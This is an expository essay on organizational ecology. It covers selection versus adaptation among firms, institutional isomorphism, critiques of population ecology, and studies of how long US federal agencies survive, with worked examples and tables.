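A plant can be profitable without being the most productive. Suppose one concrete plant makes 10 tons per hour of work and sells them at $9 a ton, while another makes 8 tons and sells them at $12 a ton because it is closer to building sites. The first is more productive, but the second takes in $96 per hour of work, compared with $90 for the first. A researcher who measured productivity by revenue would wrongly rank the second plant as more productive.

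In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the two measures, using data on both quantities and prices from US manufacturing plants. They found that technical efficiency and strong demand each helped plants survive. Efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, so earlier studies based on revenue had understated how much both factors mattered. New plants also charged less than established ones, which made their productivity look lower than it was. Selection acted on profitability, as Alchian expected. But a plant can be profitable because of its location, so its survival is weak evidence that its managers run it as well as possible.

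The link between productivity and growth has also weakened. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and two coauthors reported in 2020 that employment at US businesses had become less responsive to the businesses' productivity in recent decades. If productive firms outgrow unproductive ones by less than they used to, selection takes longer to raise an industry's average productivity.

### Removing firms that are still learning

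Selection can also eliminate firms that would have done well later. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated groups of 200 organizations, each making 20 yes-or-no policy choices, which allowed about a million combinations. The value of each choice depended on some of the others. Organizations searched for better combinations by changing one choice at a time. In each of 100 periods, organizations further behind the current leader were more likely to fail.

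Levinthal and Posen compared four ways of searching that all led to the same average performance if no organization failed. They then checked whether the survivors were the organizations that would have performed best at the end. The table gives the share of survivors that were not, when strong selection eliminated about 95 percent of the organizations.

| How organizations searched | Wrong survivors (%) |
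|---|---|
| Put every change into practice to find out if it helped | 71 |
| Tested changes in advance, across the whole organization | 65 |
| Tested changes in advance, in two departments at once | 66 |
| Tested changes in advance, in one department before the other | 77 |

Selection did much better than picking survivors at random, which would have produced an error rate of about 95 percent, but most of the survivors were still the wrong ones.

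Organizations that worked on one department at a time were the hardest to judge early. A company might perfect its product before considering marketing, then find that the marketing it needs makes much of its earlier work useless. For these organizations, the correlation between performance in period 15 and final performance was only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for those that tested changes across the whole organization. Judging organizations on past as well as current performance made errors more common for every method except putting each change straight into practice. A single early round of selection, like a venture capitalist's decision whether to keep funding a company, also produced more errors than continuous selection.

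In another simulation, organizations that tested changes in advance across the whole organization competed with equal numbers of organizations that put every change straight into practice. Those that tested first made up 63 percent of the survivors under strong selection, because their performance was steadier. This fits Hannan and Freeman's argument that selection favors reliable organizations, even though selection in the simulation depended only on performance. But the organizations' environment never changed, so the simulation left out the main reason to expect flexible organizations to do better.

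Luck can also lead selection to favor less skilled firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which this happens because a firm's luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Outstanding performance is then more likely to reflect luck than skill.

### What "as if" can establish

The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that Friedman's defenders should model the selection process directly. If selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, he wrote in a passage that Blume and Easley quote, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization." Such a model has to specify how firms behave, how long they keep behaving that way, what makes them fail and what replaces them. The survivors may well look like maximizers in a market with many small firms, lasting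 routines and stable prices, but they may not when two firms dominate the market or when survival through a bad decade depends on reserves.

Even where as-if maximization holds, it predicts what surviving firms do, not what their goals are. Two shops may both add 25 percent to their costs, one because its owner has calculated the most profitable price and the other because its founder always did. Both survive, and an observer could not tell from their pricing which owner calculates. If customers become less sensitive to price, the owner who calculates will raise the markup, while the other shop will keep it at 25 percent.

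## Imitation and pressure versus selection as causes of similarity

Two shops may both set prices 25 percent above cost because shops with other markups failed. But one owner may also have copied the other, or both may have learned the rule from the same accountant. Sociologists use the term "isomorphism" for the process by which organizations in the same setting come to resemble one another. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identified pressure from powerful outsiders, imitation, and professional norms as three causes of isomorphism other than competition.

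### Why so many kinds, and why so alike

Hannan and Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organizations, while DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations are so similar. Haveman and David argue that these questions concern two ends of one continuum, from settings where every organization is unique to settings where all are identical. Explaining one end requires explaining the other too.

The spread of a practice does not always make organizations more alike. If a share p of a field has adopted it, the chance that two organizations picked at random differ in whether they use it is 2p(1 − p). It rises from 18 percent at 10 percent adoption to 48 percent at 40 percent adoption, but is down to 32 percent at 80 percent adoption. If a study shows only that a practice is spreading, adoption may still be below 50 percent, where further spread makes the field more varied.

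### Three kinds of pressure

Coercive isomorphism comes from bodies that organizations depend on, above all the state. US law prohibited employment discrimination but left employers to work out how to show that they complied. Firms experimented with new rules and departments until courts accepted formal, merit-based rules for hiring and promotion as sufficient. Those rules then spread widely.

Normative isomorphism comes from professions, whose members carry similar training and standards from one employer to the next. Human-resources managers and labor lawyers used the ambiguity of employment law to promote solutions that would strengthen their own position. The same personnel procedures thus spread through both coercive and normative pressure. Haveman and David complain that researchers have not established when each kind of pressure is strongest, or even how distinct the kinds are.

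Organizations are most likely to imitate one another, a process called mimetic isomorphism, when nobody can be sure what leads to success. Savings and loan associations were more likely to enter a new line of business when large and profitable associations were already in it. Heather Haveman found that successful associations in a market attracted others until there were so many that competition discouraged entry. Imitation can also help to end a practice. Japanese firms that performed poorly tended to abandon guarantees of permanent employment, and they did so faster as more firms downsized.

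Blind imitation is hard to prove. An organization that follows a profitable rival into a market may have reasonably concluded that it can make money there too. Researchers have therefore checked whether adopters had the problem that a practice was meant to solve. Early adopters often did, but the link was weaker among later ones. The link would weaken anyway once most organizations with the problem had adopted the practice. Still, adopters without the problem must have had another reason, which could have been outside pressure or imitation.

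### Structures kept apart from the work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as rational, whether or not they improve the work. They called these shared beliefs myths. An organization that follows them gains legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival.

A formal structure adopted through imitation or pressure may not suit the work, so organizations keep it separate from the work, which sociologists call decoupling. They also coordinate and control their activities less closely, since inspection could expose the gap. A school might hire only certified teachers and publish an approved curriculum but seldom check what happens in lessons.

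Decoupling allows organizations to become more alike on paper while their core features stay the same. A company that appoints a sustainability officer with no budget or authority changes little beyond its organization chart. In the cascade model of organizational change, this appointment would force few further changes and so hardly raise the risk of failure. Structural inertia and institutional isomorphism can therefore occur in the same organizations.

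Decoupling also makes adoption hard to measure. As more hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for improving work processes, hospitals became more likely to choose a standard program over one designed for their own needs. Some may have mainly wanted to have a program, but a standard version can also be cheaper and better tested. Only evidence about what staff did differently could show which explanation is right.

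### When the dissimilar fail

Competitive isomorphism can occur without imitation or outside pressure. Suppose trucking companies with old engines spend more on fuel than their rivals, and customers choose by price alone. The companies with old engines lose money and close, so those that remain all have new engines.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the 1983 paper, Powell (2023) explains that organizations in the same niche become similar in the way Hannan and Freeman described if competition is fierce and selection by performance is intense. Otherwise, they may still become similar if they belong to a well-structured field and share a regulator, cannot tell what brings success, or employ members of an active profession. DiMaggio and Powell had drawn on research into publishers, public television and arts organizations, where success is often hard to define or predict.

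The division between selection and imitation is useful but too simple. Savings and loan associations both competed with and imitated one another, so we can't tell from the strength of competition which process made a group of firms alike.

Selection can explain very little of how a practice spreads among organizations that almost never dissolve, such as cities. In 1983 Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with formal hiring rules, spread among US cities. It spread faster where states required it than where they only encouraged it.

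### Counting conversions and replacements

Where organizations do fail, researchers have to follow each one and record whether it converted, closed or was new. Suppose a field has 100 organizations, and the share with an ethics committee rises from 40 to 80 percent in ten years. The table shows four ways this could happen, assuming that no organization gives up its committee. The last three columns divide the 40-percentage-point increase using the Price equation, with a separate term for newcomers.

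| What happened | Failures (with / without a committee) | Conversions | Newcomers (with / without a committee) | Points from sorting | Points from conversion | Points from newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing organizations adopted | 0 / 0 | 40 | 0 / 0 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Organizations without committees failed | 0 / 50 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Founders adopted | 30 / 45 | 0 | 70 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
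| A mixture | 4 / 24 | 18 | 26 / 2 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

In the mixture, the failures leave 36 organizations with a committee and 36 without, so sorting raises the share with one from 40 to 50 percent. Eighteen of those without a committee then create one, which raises the share to 75 percent (54 of 72). The newcomers raise it to 80 percent (80 of 100).

Replacement alone is not evidence of selection for the committee. When the whole increase comes from new organizations founded with a committee, three-quarters of the original organizations disappear, but those with a committee fail at the same rate as those without one. The founders may have copied one another or had to satisfy a licensing rule. A researcher who saw many organizations replaced and none adopt a committee could mistake imitation by founders for selection among organizations.

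The timing of observations also matters. If an organization creates a committee in year 2 and closes in year 5, a comparison of the first and last years counts it as having failed without a committee, even if the cost of the committee caused the failure. Yearly records avoid most of this error.

Even an organization's legal purpose can change, as when nonprofit health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care to members for a fixed fee, became for-profit after a radical change in their environment. According to Singh and Lumsden, a study of these conversions found that older organizations took longer to convert, which fits the idea that inertia grows with age. To find out how much of the growth in for-profit care came from conversion, a researcher would also have to count the closures and foundings of both nonprofit and for-profit organizations.

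### Whether adoption is what helps adopters survive

Even if adopters survive more often, what they adopted may not be the reason. Suppose that 5 percent of accredited clinics and 12 percent of unaccredited ones close each year. The gap may exist only because stronger clinics were more likely to become accredited, and the same possibility arises in the studies of organizational change.

A law requiring every clinic to become accredited would test whether accreditation itself helps clinics survive. If accreditation only helps a clinic win a larger share of a fixed pool of grants, the overall closure rate might not change, but newly accredited clinics should close less often than before and those accredited earlier should close more often. If neither group's rate changes, the original gap in closure rates probably reflected differences between the clinics that sought accreditation and those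 that did not.

Researchers can also study how accreditation helps clinics survive. If it improves treatment, patients at accredited clinics should have fewer complications. If it only makes clinics look respectable, accredited clinics should win more grants and contracts without treating patients any better. Either effect could lower the failure rate, but only the first would show that selection favors better medical work.

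### Legitimacy and survival in Toronto

In 1986 Singh, Tucker and House reported that acquiring external legitimacy and institutional support significantly lowered the death rate of Toronto's voluntary social service organizations. In 1991 Joel Baum and Christine Oliver found a similar benefit among the city's child care centers. Links to powerful government bodies reduced the high failure rates of young and small centers, and ties to government and community institutions reduced the harm from organizational change.

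These studies measured outside support separately from the number of organizations, which avoids the main weakness in the dispute over density as a measure of legitimacy. The results fit Meyer and Rowan's claim that legitimacy improves survival. But official bodies may choose to support organizations that already look likely to last. Their support can also bring money, which might help an organization survive even if the support didn't make it more respected.

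Singh, Tucker and Meinhard later found that government programs and policies affected how often organizations of the same kind were founded and failed. Both favorable and unfavorable policies also made existing organizations change their features more often. Singh and Lumsden knew of no earlier test of this last effect, although it is central to institutional theory.

Government policy in Toronto affected founding, failure and change within organizations, but these effects do not show how much each process contributed to similarity. An organization that changes may become less like the others, and a large effect on a rare event can matter less than a small effect on a common one. Policy changes influenced the founding of specialists but had no significant effect on the founding of generalists.

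### When institutions decide what survives

Selection and institutional pressure can work together, because laws and shared beliefs help determine which organizations survive. Hannan and Freeman's argument about inertia combines the two, since it starts from modern societies' demand for reliability and accountability.

The decline of large US conglomerates in the 1980s is another example. People had thought of a company as a single body that nobody should dismember. Haveman and David explain that this idea lost legitimacy as evidence mounted that conglomerates were inefficient. This change in beliefs made takeovers acceptable, and buyers took over many conglomerates and broke them up.

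Institutions can also affect survival without affecting ordinary measures of success, such as sales. In a study of local newspapers, Carroll and Yangchung Paul Huo found that political turmoil influenced foundings and failures but not circulation. Customers, competitors and suppliers had more effect on circulation than on foundings and failures.

The threat of failure can make organizations convert before selection removes them. Suppose that 40 of 100 clinics are accredited when the government threatens to close the others unless they apply. Of the other 60, 36 gain accreditation, five close, and 19 receive extensions. The accredited share rises from 40 percent to 80 percent (76 of 95). In the Price equation, conversion accounts for 37.9 points of the increase and sorting for only 2.1, although fear of closure caused the conversions.

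A small sorting term therefore doesn't show that organizations could safely ignore the pressure. To test whether the threat mattered, researchers could compare clinics that faced closure with similar clinics in places where accreditation stayed voluntary. If both groups converted at the same rate, imitation or professional norms would explain the change better than fear of closure.

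## Objections to population ecology as a theory of organizations

Critics have long complained that theories of selection leave out managers who notice threats and act on them, such as those who apply for accreditation to keep a clinic from closing. They usually target population ecology, the part of organizational ecology that explains change in a population of organizations by foundings and failures. Carroll thought it unfortunate that people equated population ecology with the whole field, which also studies the life cycles of individual organizations.

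### Managers and failure rates

Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, classified theories by whether they study single organizations or populations, and by whether they attribute outcomes to circumstances or to people's choices. They placed population ecology among the theories that study populations and attribute outcomes to circumstances. In such theories, they wrote, the manager's role is "inactive" or at most symbolic, because an organization either happens to fit its niche or disappears. Theories of strategic choice instead describe managers who shape their surroundings, for example by choosing strategies that keep newcomers out of an industry. In 1995 the organization theorist Lex Donaldson included population ecology among the theories he called anti-management.

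Critics usually call this fault determinism, by which they may mean that ecologists deny managers any freedom, trace everything to the environment, or expect every badly suited organization to fail. Singh and Lumsden reject all three charges. Hannan and Freeman accepted that leaders help organizations adapt, and they saw the environment as mainly other organizations, so the pressure on one firm partly reflects decisions made at others. Ecologists have linked failure to many causes, including age, size and outside support. A failure hazard is a probability, so a badly suited organization may still last a long time.

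We can infer little about any one organization from a claim about a rate. Suppose that each of 1,000 firms may fail independently of the others, and that their average chance of failing this year is 10 percent. Between 80 and 120 firms will probably fail, but we can't tell which ones from the rate. Skilled managers might run half the firms and cut their chance of failing to 5 percent, while the other half face a 15 percent chance. The average would still be 10 percent, and the forecast of total failures would be as good as before.

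This reply makes ecology compatible with the importance of managers, but it does not show that managers are irrelevant. If better training brought every firm's chance of failing down to 5 percent, a theory without managers could not explain the fall. If large firms attract better managers, leaving managers out will also make an effect of management look like an effect of size. Singh and Lumsden accept a related complaint, that ecologists have paid too little attention to change within organizations.

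### Firms that shape their own environment

Perrow and others also objected that ecologists study trivial organizations and neglect the giant corporations that matter most to the economy. A giant company may be able to change the law and buy its competitors, while a restaurant has to accept both. Most firms that close are small, so a theory that explains most closures may explain little about where people work.

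According to Astley and Van de Ven, population ecologists admitted that selection explains small, powerless organizations much better than large ones with political connections. A small organization usually depends on a single niche, but a large one can operate in several and move money from a declining business to a growing one. The large organization may therefore survive even if each of its divisions is inert. Astley and Van de Ven add that turnover among large corporations fell markedly during the twentieth century.

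Singh and Lumsden reply that several ecological studies include large organizations, and that selection affects these too, though researchers may need longer records to see it. More than a fifth of the Fortune 500, well over 100 companies, left the list in about five years during the 1980s, but many had been bought or had only shrunk. Singh and Lumsden concede that selection probably matters less for large organizations than for small ones.

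A better reply is that ecologists can study a powerful organization as part of other organizations' environment. William Barnett and Glenn Carroll did this with American telephone companies between 1902 and 1942. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, the dominant company, AT&T, agreed with the US government to limit its purchases of competitors and open its long-distance lines to independent companies. Barnett and Carroll found that large and small telephone companies had benefited from each other's presence before the agreement but competed after it. The attempt to restrain AT&T had thus increased competition among the other companies. The study does not explain how AT&T became so powerful, which is what most interests critics like Perrow.

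### Loose terms and convenient populations

Young (1988), in *Is population ecology a useful paradigm for the study of organizations*, argued that concepts such as birth and death are problematic when applied to organizations, and considered it a fatal flaw that ecologists had no definitions that work in every setting. Freeman and Hannan published a rebuttal in 1989. Singh and Lumsden also disagreed, arguing that such definitions may not exist, that any theory of organizations faces the same difficulty, and that a definition only needs to be reasonable for the population being studied. Legal incorporation, for example, is a meaningful starting point because the organization can then take on obligations and be liable for them.

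This defense works well for individual studies but less well for general claims that combine them. If one researcher counts mergers as deaths and another does not, a difference between the populations they study may come from their definitions. The 1983 study of unions, chipmakers and newspapers shows that this risk is real, since age affected mergers and dissolutions differently.

The populations that ecologists have studied are also not a random sample. Ecologists need records that cover many decades, so they have favored unions, newspapers, breweries and other organizations that left good archives. A population may have good records because the state licensed or taxed it, and it may have faced different pressures from one that was poorly recorded. The variety of populations studied is reassuring, but a claim supported by nine studies out of ten is not necessarily true of nine populations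 out of ten.

### Whether organizations inherit anything

In 2009 the philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued that organizational ecology is not a Darwinian theory, although Hannan and Freeman had presented it as one. Organizational ecologists define a population by its members' shared form, while biologists define one as a group of organisms connected by descent and mating. A line of descent can change without limit, so fish can have land animals among their descendants, but an organization that loses its defining form leaves the population. If a newspaper turns into a data company, the newspaper population has lost a member but has not evolved.

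The philosopher John Lemos defended organizational ecology by arguing that sets of organizations can be real entities. Scholz and Reydon replied that Lemos had confused evolution with the survival of the fittest. Evolution also requires that better-adapted entities reproduce more.

Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, accepted Reydon and Scholz's criticism of how ecologists define populations but not their conclusion. Dollimore considers organizational ecology an incomplete Darwinian theory because it lacks an account of inheritance, which organizational routines could supply. The proposal uses the philosopher David Hull's terms "replicator" and "interactor". A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure largely intact when it is copied. An interactor, such as an animal, carries replicators, and its success or failure affects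 how many copies they leave.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, proposed that routines are replicators and firms are their interactors. They adopted a strict test for replication. The original must help to cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original and get the relevant information from it, and the process must turn one thing into two. When a trainee picks up a colleague's way of handling complaints, the copying seems to meet all these conditions.

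Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, agreed that routines might be replicators but denied that firms are the right kind of interactor. They wrote that successful organizations do not breed at all, let alone "breed true." They also saw no reason to think that routines pass mainly to organizations of the same kind. Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, extended the objection to the broader theory that Hodgson defends in *Understanding Organizational Evolution*. Hodgson holds that variation, inheritance and selection operate in any population whose members compete for scarce resources and can pass on information. In this theory, selection and adaptation work together, so a company could learn a better procedure and pass it on.

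In a second article, also called *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2013), Dollimore replied with examples of organizations that do have offspring. Employees who leave a company to start their own often take its routines with them. In the hard disk industry, know-how from the parent company affected whether such spin-offs formed and survived. Franchises copy a proven business from one outlet to the next. Dollimore added that biologists also have trouble defining populations, since a definition based on interbreeding does not fit organisms that reproduce asexually.

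These examples refute the claim that organizations never reproduce, but they do not show that most populations evolve this way. To find out, researchers would have to record where founders previously worked and whether spin-offs resemble their parents more than they resemble other firms. They would also have to check whether successful companies produce more spin-offs than failing ones. If people mostly leave to start their own firms when their employer is in trouble, spin-offs could spread the routines of failing companies.

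Routines can also outlive the firms that use them. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, count a firm as an interactor only if its routines would probably perish with it. When a bankrupt company's staff take its methods to a competitor, the methods survive even though selection has removed the company.

### What a filter cannot build

Whether selection among organizations is "Darwinian" matters because selection can do much less without inheritance. Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish subset selection from generative selection. Subset selection removes some members of a population and keeps the rest, as bankruptcy does. Each round reduces variety, so the process eventually stops. In generative selection, successful members leave imperfect copies, which supply new variety for the next round.

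Suppose an organization's design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, each with one right answer, and founders produce 100 designs by tossing coins. The average design has 10 right answers, and the best typically has about 15. In each round, a filter removes the worse half of the designs, whereas a copying process makes 100 copies of the best design, reverses one choice at random in each, and keeps the best copy. The table shows a typical result.

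| Round | Designs left in the filter | Right answers in the filter's best design | Right answers in the copying process's best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 20 |

By the time one design is left, the filter has raised the average from 10 right answers to 15. It can also make a rare trait universal. But it cannot produce a design that was not among the original 100, and the chance that one of those had all 20 answers right is about 1 in 10,500. The copying process produces such a design after trying 600, because among 100 copies at least one almost always corrects a mistake. Founders who kept tossing coins would need to try about a million designs on average.

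The result depends on how faithful the copies are. If a coin toss decided all 20 choices in every copy, each round would start from scratch and the best design would again have about 15 right answers. If every copy were exact, the score would stay at 15. A franchise that insists on exact copying can therefore spread a good design without improving it. A developer can also make an exact copy of an AI model's weights before altering them, but companies have no equivalent.

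Real designs are harder to improve than this one because the value of one choice often depends on others. Copying with single changes can then get stuck at a design that no single change improves, like Alchian's grasshopper on its rock. What helps an organization succeed may also be impossible to pass on. A restaurant may thrive because of its location, but a cook who leaves to open another takes only the recipes. Knudsen (2019), in *The role of selection processes*, distinguishes the properties that selection acts on from those that organizations transmit. Knudsen's simulations also confirmed that the two kinds of selection have importantly different consequences.

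Complex designs can arise without reproduction. A single organization that started with 15 right answers, tried one random change at a time and undid every change that failed would need about 46 trials on average to get all 20 right. But this is adaptation, which Hannan and Freeman expected to be difficult and dangerous for core features. Founders can also learn from existing organizations instead of choosing at random. Singh and Lumsden describe new forms as the work of entrepreneurs whom others rush to imitate, and they accept that this differs from biological descent. The design of a modern hospital probably came from some mixture of invention, imitation and learning, because sorting among random designs would be very unlikely to produce it.

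### What the approach can claim if the critics are right

Ecologists' estimates of failure rates can be accurate even if managers decide the fate of every firm, but a full explanation of why one group fails more often than another may then have to include how its managers behave. If giant corporations were exempted, the theory would still cover most organizations, since most are small, but it would exclude much of the economy and most political power. A finding that young unions dissolve more often than old ones stands even if no single definition of death works everywhere. The claim that young organizations in general die more often would then need separate support for each way an organization can end.

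Conceding that organizations do not reproduce would weaken the theory more, but would not undermine its account of inertia. In the example of rigid and flexible organizations, the share of rigid ones rose without any organization copying itself. Sorting can therefore explain why rigid organizations are common, but not how anyone came to design the first labor union or microbrewery.

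## Whether persistence comes from selection or from striving

Critics who think population ecology neglects managers say that old organizations survived because the people running them worked to keep them open. An ecologist can answer that the people running organizations that closed may have worked just as hard. To settle the question, researchers have to compare organizations that lasted with organizations that did not.

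### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose a country has many museums more than a century old. Perhaps these museums happened to own their buildings, while others rented and closed when rents rose. The old museums would then have persisted through selection, without striving to.

Alternatively, some museums may have courted donors and lobbied the city council, and closed less often than museums that only put on exhibitions. Selection would then have favored museums that tried to survive. Both explanations involve selection, but the earlier one doesn't require any museum to have a drive to survive. In this one, selection can make that drive more common only if some museums already have it.

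Striving could also be common without selection. Curators who like their jobs may defend their museums even in a country where no museum has ever closed. Outsiders may also keep a museum open without any effort from its staff, as when a proud city council pays its bills.

Suppose that 20 of 100 new museums make serious efforts to survive. The table shows the share making such efforts among museums still open ten years later, first if half of all museums close and then if only a tenth do. Under sorting of strivers, the efforts cut a museum's risk of closing by more than half. Under striving without selection, the efforts do not affect survival, but half of the surviving museums that were not making them at first later start.

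| Explanation | Where half close (%) | Where a tenth close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting without striving | 20 | 20 |
| Sorting of strivers | 32 | 21 |
| Striving without selection | 60 | 60 |
| Outside support | 20 | 20 |

Researchers could learn whether persistence comes from selection or from striving by recording how hard each organization tries to survive when it is founded, following it over time, and comparing places where failure is common with places where it is rare. To distinguish the effect of outside support from that of selection without striving, they would need to observe what happens when the support is withdrawn. A museum that depends on a council grant should close soon after a new council cancels the grant, while one that owns its building and covers its own costs should stay open.

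The explanations also differ over organizations that have lost their purpose or perform badly. If organizations strive to survive, those that have lost their purpose should look for a new one. If outsiders keep an organization going, it should last as long as it is useful to them, whatever its stated goals. Sorting without striving leads to no general prediction, since a museum with a large endowment could last for years without visitors, while one that depended on ticket sales could not.

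### Organizations that perform badly and stay open

In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), Meyer and Zucker argued that, contrary to the market selection hypothesis, many organizations perform badly year after year and still survive. They attributed this to the competing interests of owners, managers, workers and the public, some of whom may want an organization to continue even if it does not achieve its goals.

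Suppose a factory loses $2 million a year, and its owners could sell the land for $10 million and earn 5 percent a year on the money. Its 400 workers would each earn $15,000 a year less elsewhere, a total of $6 million a year. If the workers give up $2.5 million a year in pay, they cover the loss and give the owners the $500,000 they would have earned from selling the land. The factory stays open, although it cannot pay its old wages, and the workers are still $3.5 million a year better off than if it had closed.

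The workers in this example are striving, though more for their jobs than for the factory. If the state paid the $2.5 million instead, the factory would survive through outside support. Permanently failing organizations are good evidence against the view that only efficient organizations last, but they do not by themselves favor one of the other explanations. Collecting such cases also cannot show how common they are, because that requires counting the poor performers that closed.

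In 1997 Javier Gimeno, Timothy Folta, Arnold Cooper and Carolyn Woo studied 1,547 people who had started businesses in the United States. In their model, an owner closes a business when its performance drops below a threshold that differs from owner to owner. The threshold is higher for someone who could earn more elsewhere, and lower for someone who enjoys running a business or would find it hard to change occupation. The results supported the model, so a business could outlast a more profitable one if its owner would accept less.

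In a hypothetical population of 120 businesses, half of the owners will close if they earn less than $30,000 a year, and the other half will close if they earn less than $50,000. In each group, 20 businesses earn $25,000, 20 earn $40,000 and 20 earn $60,000. The owners with the lower threshold keep 40 businesses open, and the others keep 20. Owners willing to accept low returns have therefore gone from half of the population to two-thirds, and their surviving businesses earn an average of $50,000, compared with $60,000 for the others.

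This is selection for a trait that owners may have had from the start, which resembles selecting owners who strive to keep their businesses alive. But an owner who accepts $40,000 because they enjoy being the boss may do nothing to protect the business, and may be just as happy running a different one. Gimeno and his coauthors also had to infer the thresholds from owners' backgrounds and circumstances, which can affect performance too. A degree, for example, may help an owner run the business and also make it easier to find a well-paid job.

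### How often federal agencies close

Government agencies should be a good place to look for striving without selection, because people have long believed that they almost never close. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 agencies from 1923, 27 had disappeared, which is 15 percent, or about 0.3 percent a year.

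When so few agencies close, selection can change the mix of agencies only slightly. Suppose that 88 of the 175 agencies courted supporters in 1923 and 87 did not. Even if all 27 closures were among the 87, the share courting supporters would have risen only from 50 to 59 percent. If nearly every agency courted supporters by 1973, most must have done so from the start or learned to.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that agencies close much more often than this. He listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the federal government's official manual, leaving out advisory bodies and some other kinds. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. Lewis's article misprints the share as 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so they closed at about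 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. If that rate held steady, 86 percent of a group of agencies would be gone in 50 years.

Lewis gives several reasons for the difference. Kaufman studied only agencies in executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. His method also missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. The 1923 list had a similar bias, because it contained only agencies that had lasted until then. Suppose a government founds four agencies a year for 60 years. Two are fragile, with a 10 percent chance of closing each year, and two are sturdy, with a 0.5 percent chance. At the end, about 20 fragile and 104 sturdy agencies will be open, so fragile agencies will be only 16 percent of the list even though they were half of those founded. A researcher who starts from the list will conclude that agencies hardly ever close, partly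 because selection has already removed most of the fragile ones.

The two studies also covered different periods, and Lewis accepts that agencies founded since 1946 could be less durable than older ones. But Lewis suspects that older agencies seem so durable partly because people have forgotten the ones that no longer exist, such as the US Shipping Board.

Lewis's definition of an ending raises the termination rate. An agency counted as terminated if it lost its name, location and function, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining functions. The definition is reasonable for a study of organizations, but it means that the work of government lasts longer than the agencies that do it. If the agencies' own efforts were the main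 reason the work continued, more of the agencies should have survived.

### Allies, opponents and age

Lewis's main finding was that politics affects how long agencies last. An agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders were then less likely to hold either. Outsiders thus had a large influence on survival, but Lewis did not measure what agencies did to defend themselves. Some may have lasted because they were good at finding allies in both parties.

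In older theories, agencies play a more active part in their own survival. Herbert Simon and his coauthors wrote in 1950 that each agency seeks support among legislators, clients and other groups to carry on its program and survive. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi later argued that these ties strengthen with time. If so, an agency should be in most danger right after its creation and become steadily safer.

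Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this prediction on the agencies Lewis had studied. The hazard of closure rose until agencies were five years old, then fell. Carpenter and Lewis explain the rise by arguing that closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until scandals or failures have shown them that it is ineffective or disloyal. In support of this, agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was high. A closure brings severance pay, relocation costs and spending to win over opponents, and the programs often continue anyway, even though politicians say they close agencies to save money. An agency can therefore survive because closing it costs too much, even if no one tries to save it.

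The decline after year five fits the idea that agencies build up support, but sorting alone could also produce it.

### What founders built in

In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) studied 63 federal organizations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All of them began during an economic crisis, under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, so differences in founding conditions could not easily explain why some lasted longer. About 30 percent lasted five years or less, and 32 percent lasted at least 50. Sixteen still existed in 2007.

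Some features at founding were associated with longer lives. Organizations that Congress had created by law had lasted an average of 36.9 years by 2007, compared with 22.8 for the others. Those outside any existing agency had lasted an average of 35.9 years, compared with 22.8 for those inside one. Lewis had also found that, among the later agencies, those with a basis in law closed at about half the rate of those that presidents or departments had set up on their own authority.

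A legal basis protects an agency because opponents need a new law to abolish it, even if the agency's staff care little about its survival. The agency can therefore persist through selection, without any striving by its staff. The politicians who founded it may have been the ones striving to make it last. Political scientists use the term "hardwiring" for founders' efforts to protect a new agency from their successors.

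Boin and colleagues found that the effects of design changed as organizations aged, and concluded that the capacity to adapt matters as much as clever design. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If badly protected organizations close early, the survivors will differ less in fragility, and design will seem to matter less at later ages even if none of them has adapted.

Political hostility can explain only some of the closures among New Deal organizations. Just over half of the organizations lasted no more than 12 years and never faced a Republican president or Congress. Of those that closed, 83 percent did so while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut government, did not abolish any of them.

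### Agencies that outlived their purpose

Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) complained about the Federal Energy Administration. The government had set up the agency to deal with the 1973 Arab oil embargo and expected to need it for a couple of years. By 1976 the embargo was over, but the agency had a permanent purpose in making the country independent of imported fuel. This looks like striving, though the magazine also noted that almost everyone in politics had come to accept the new goal. The agency lasted only until 1977, when Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy.

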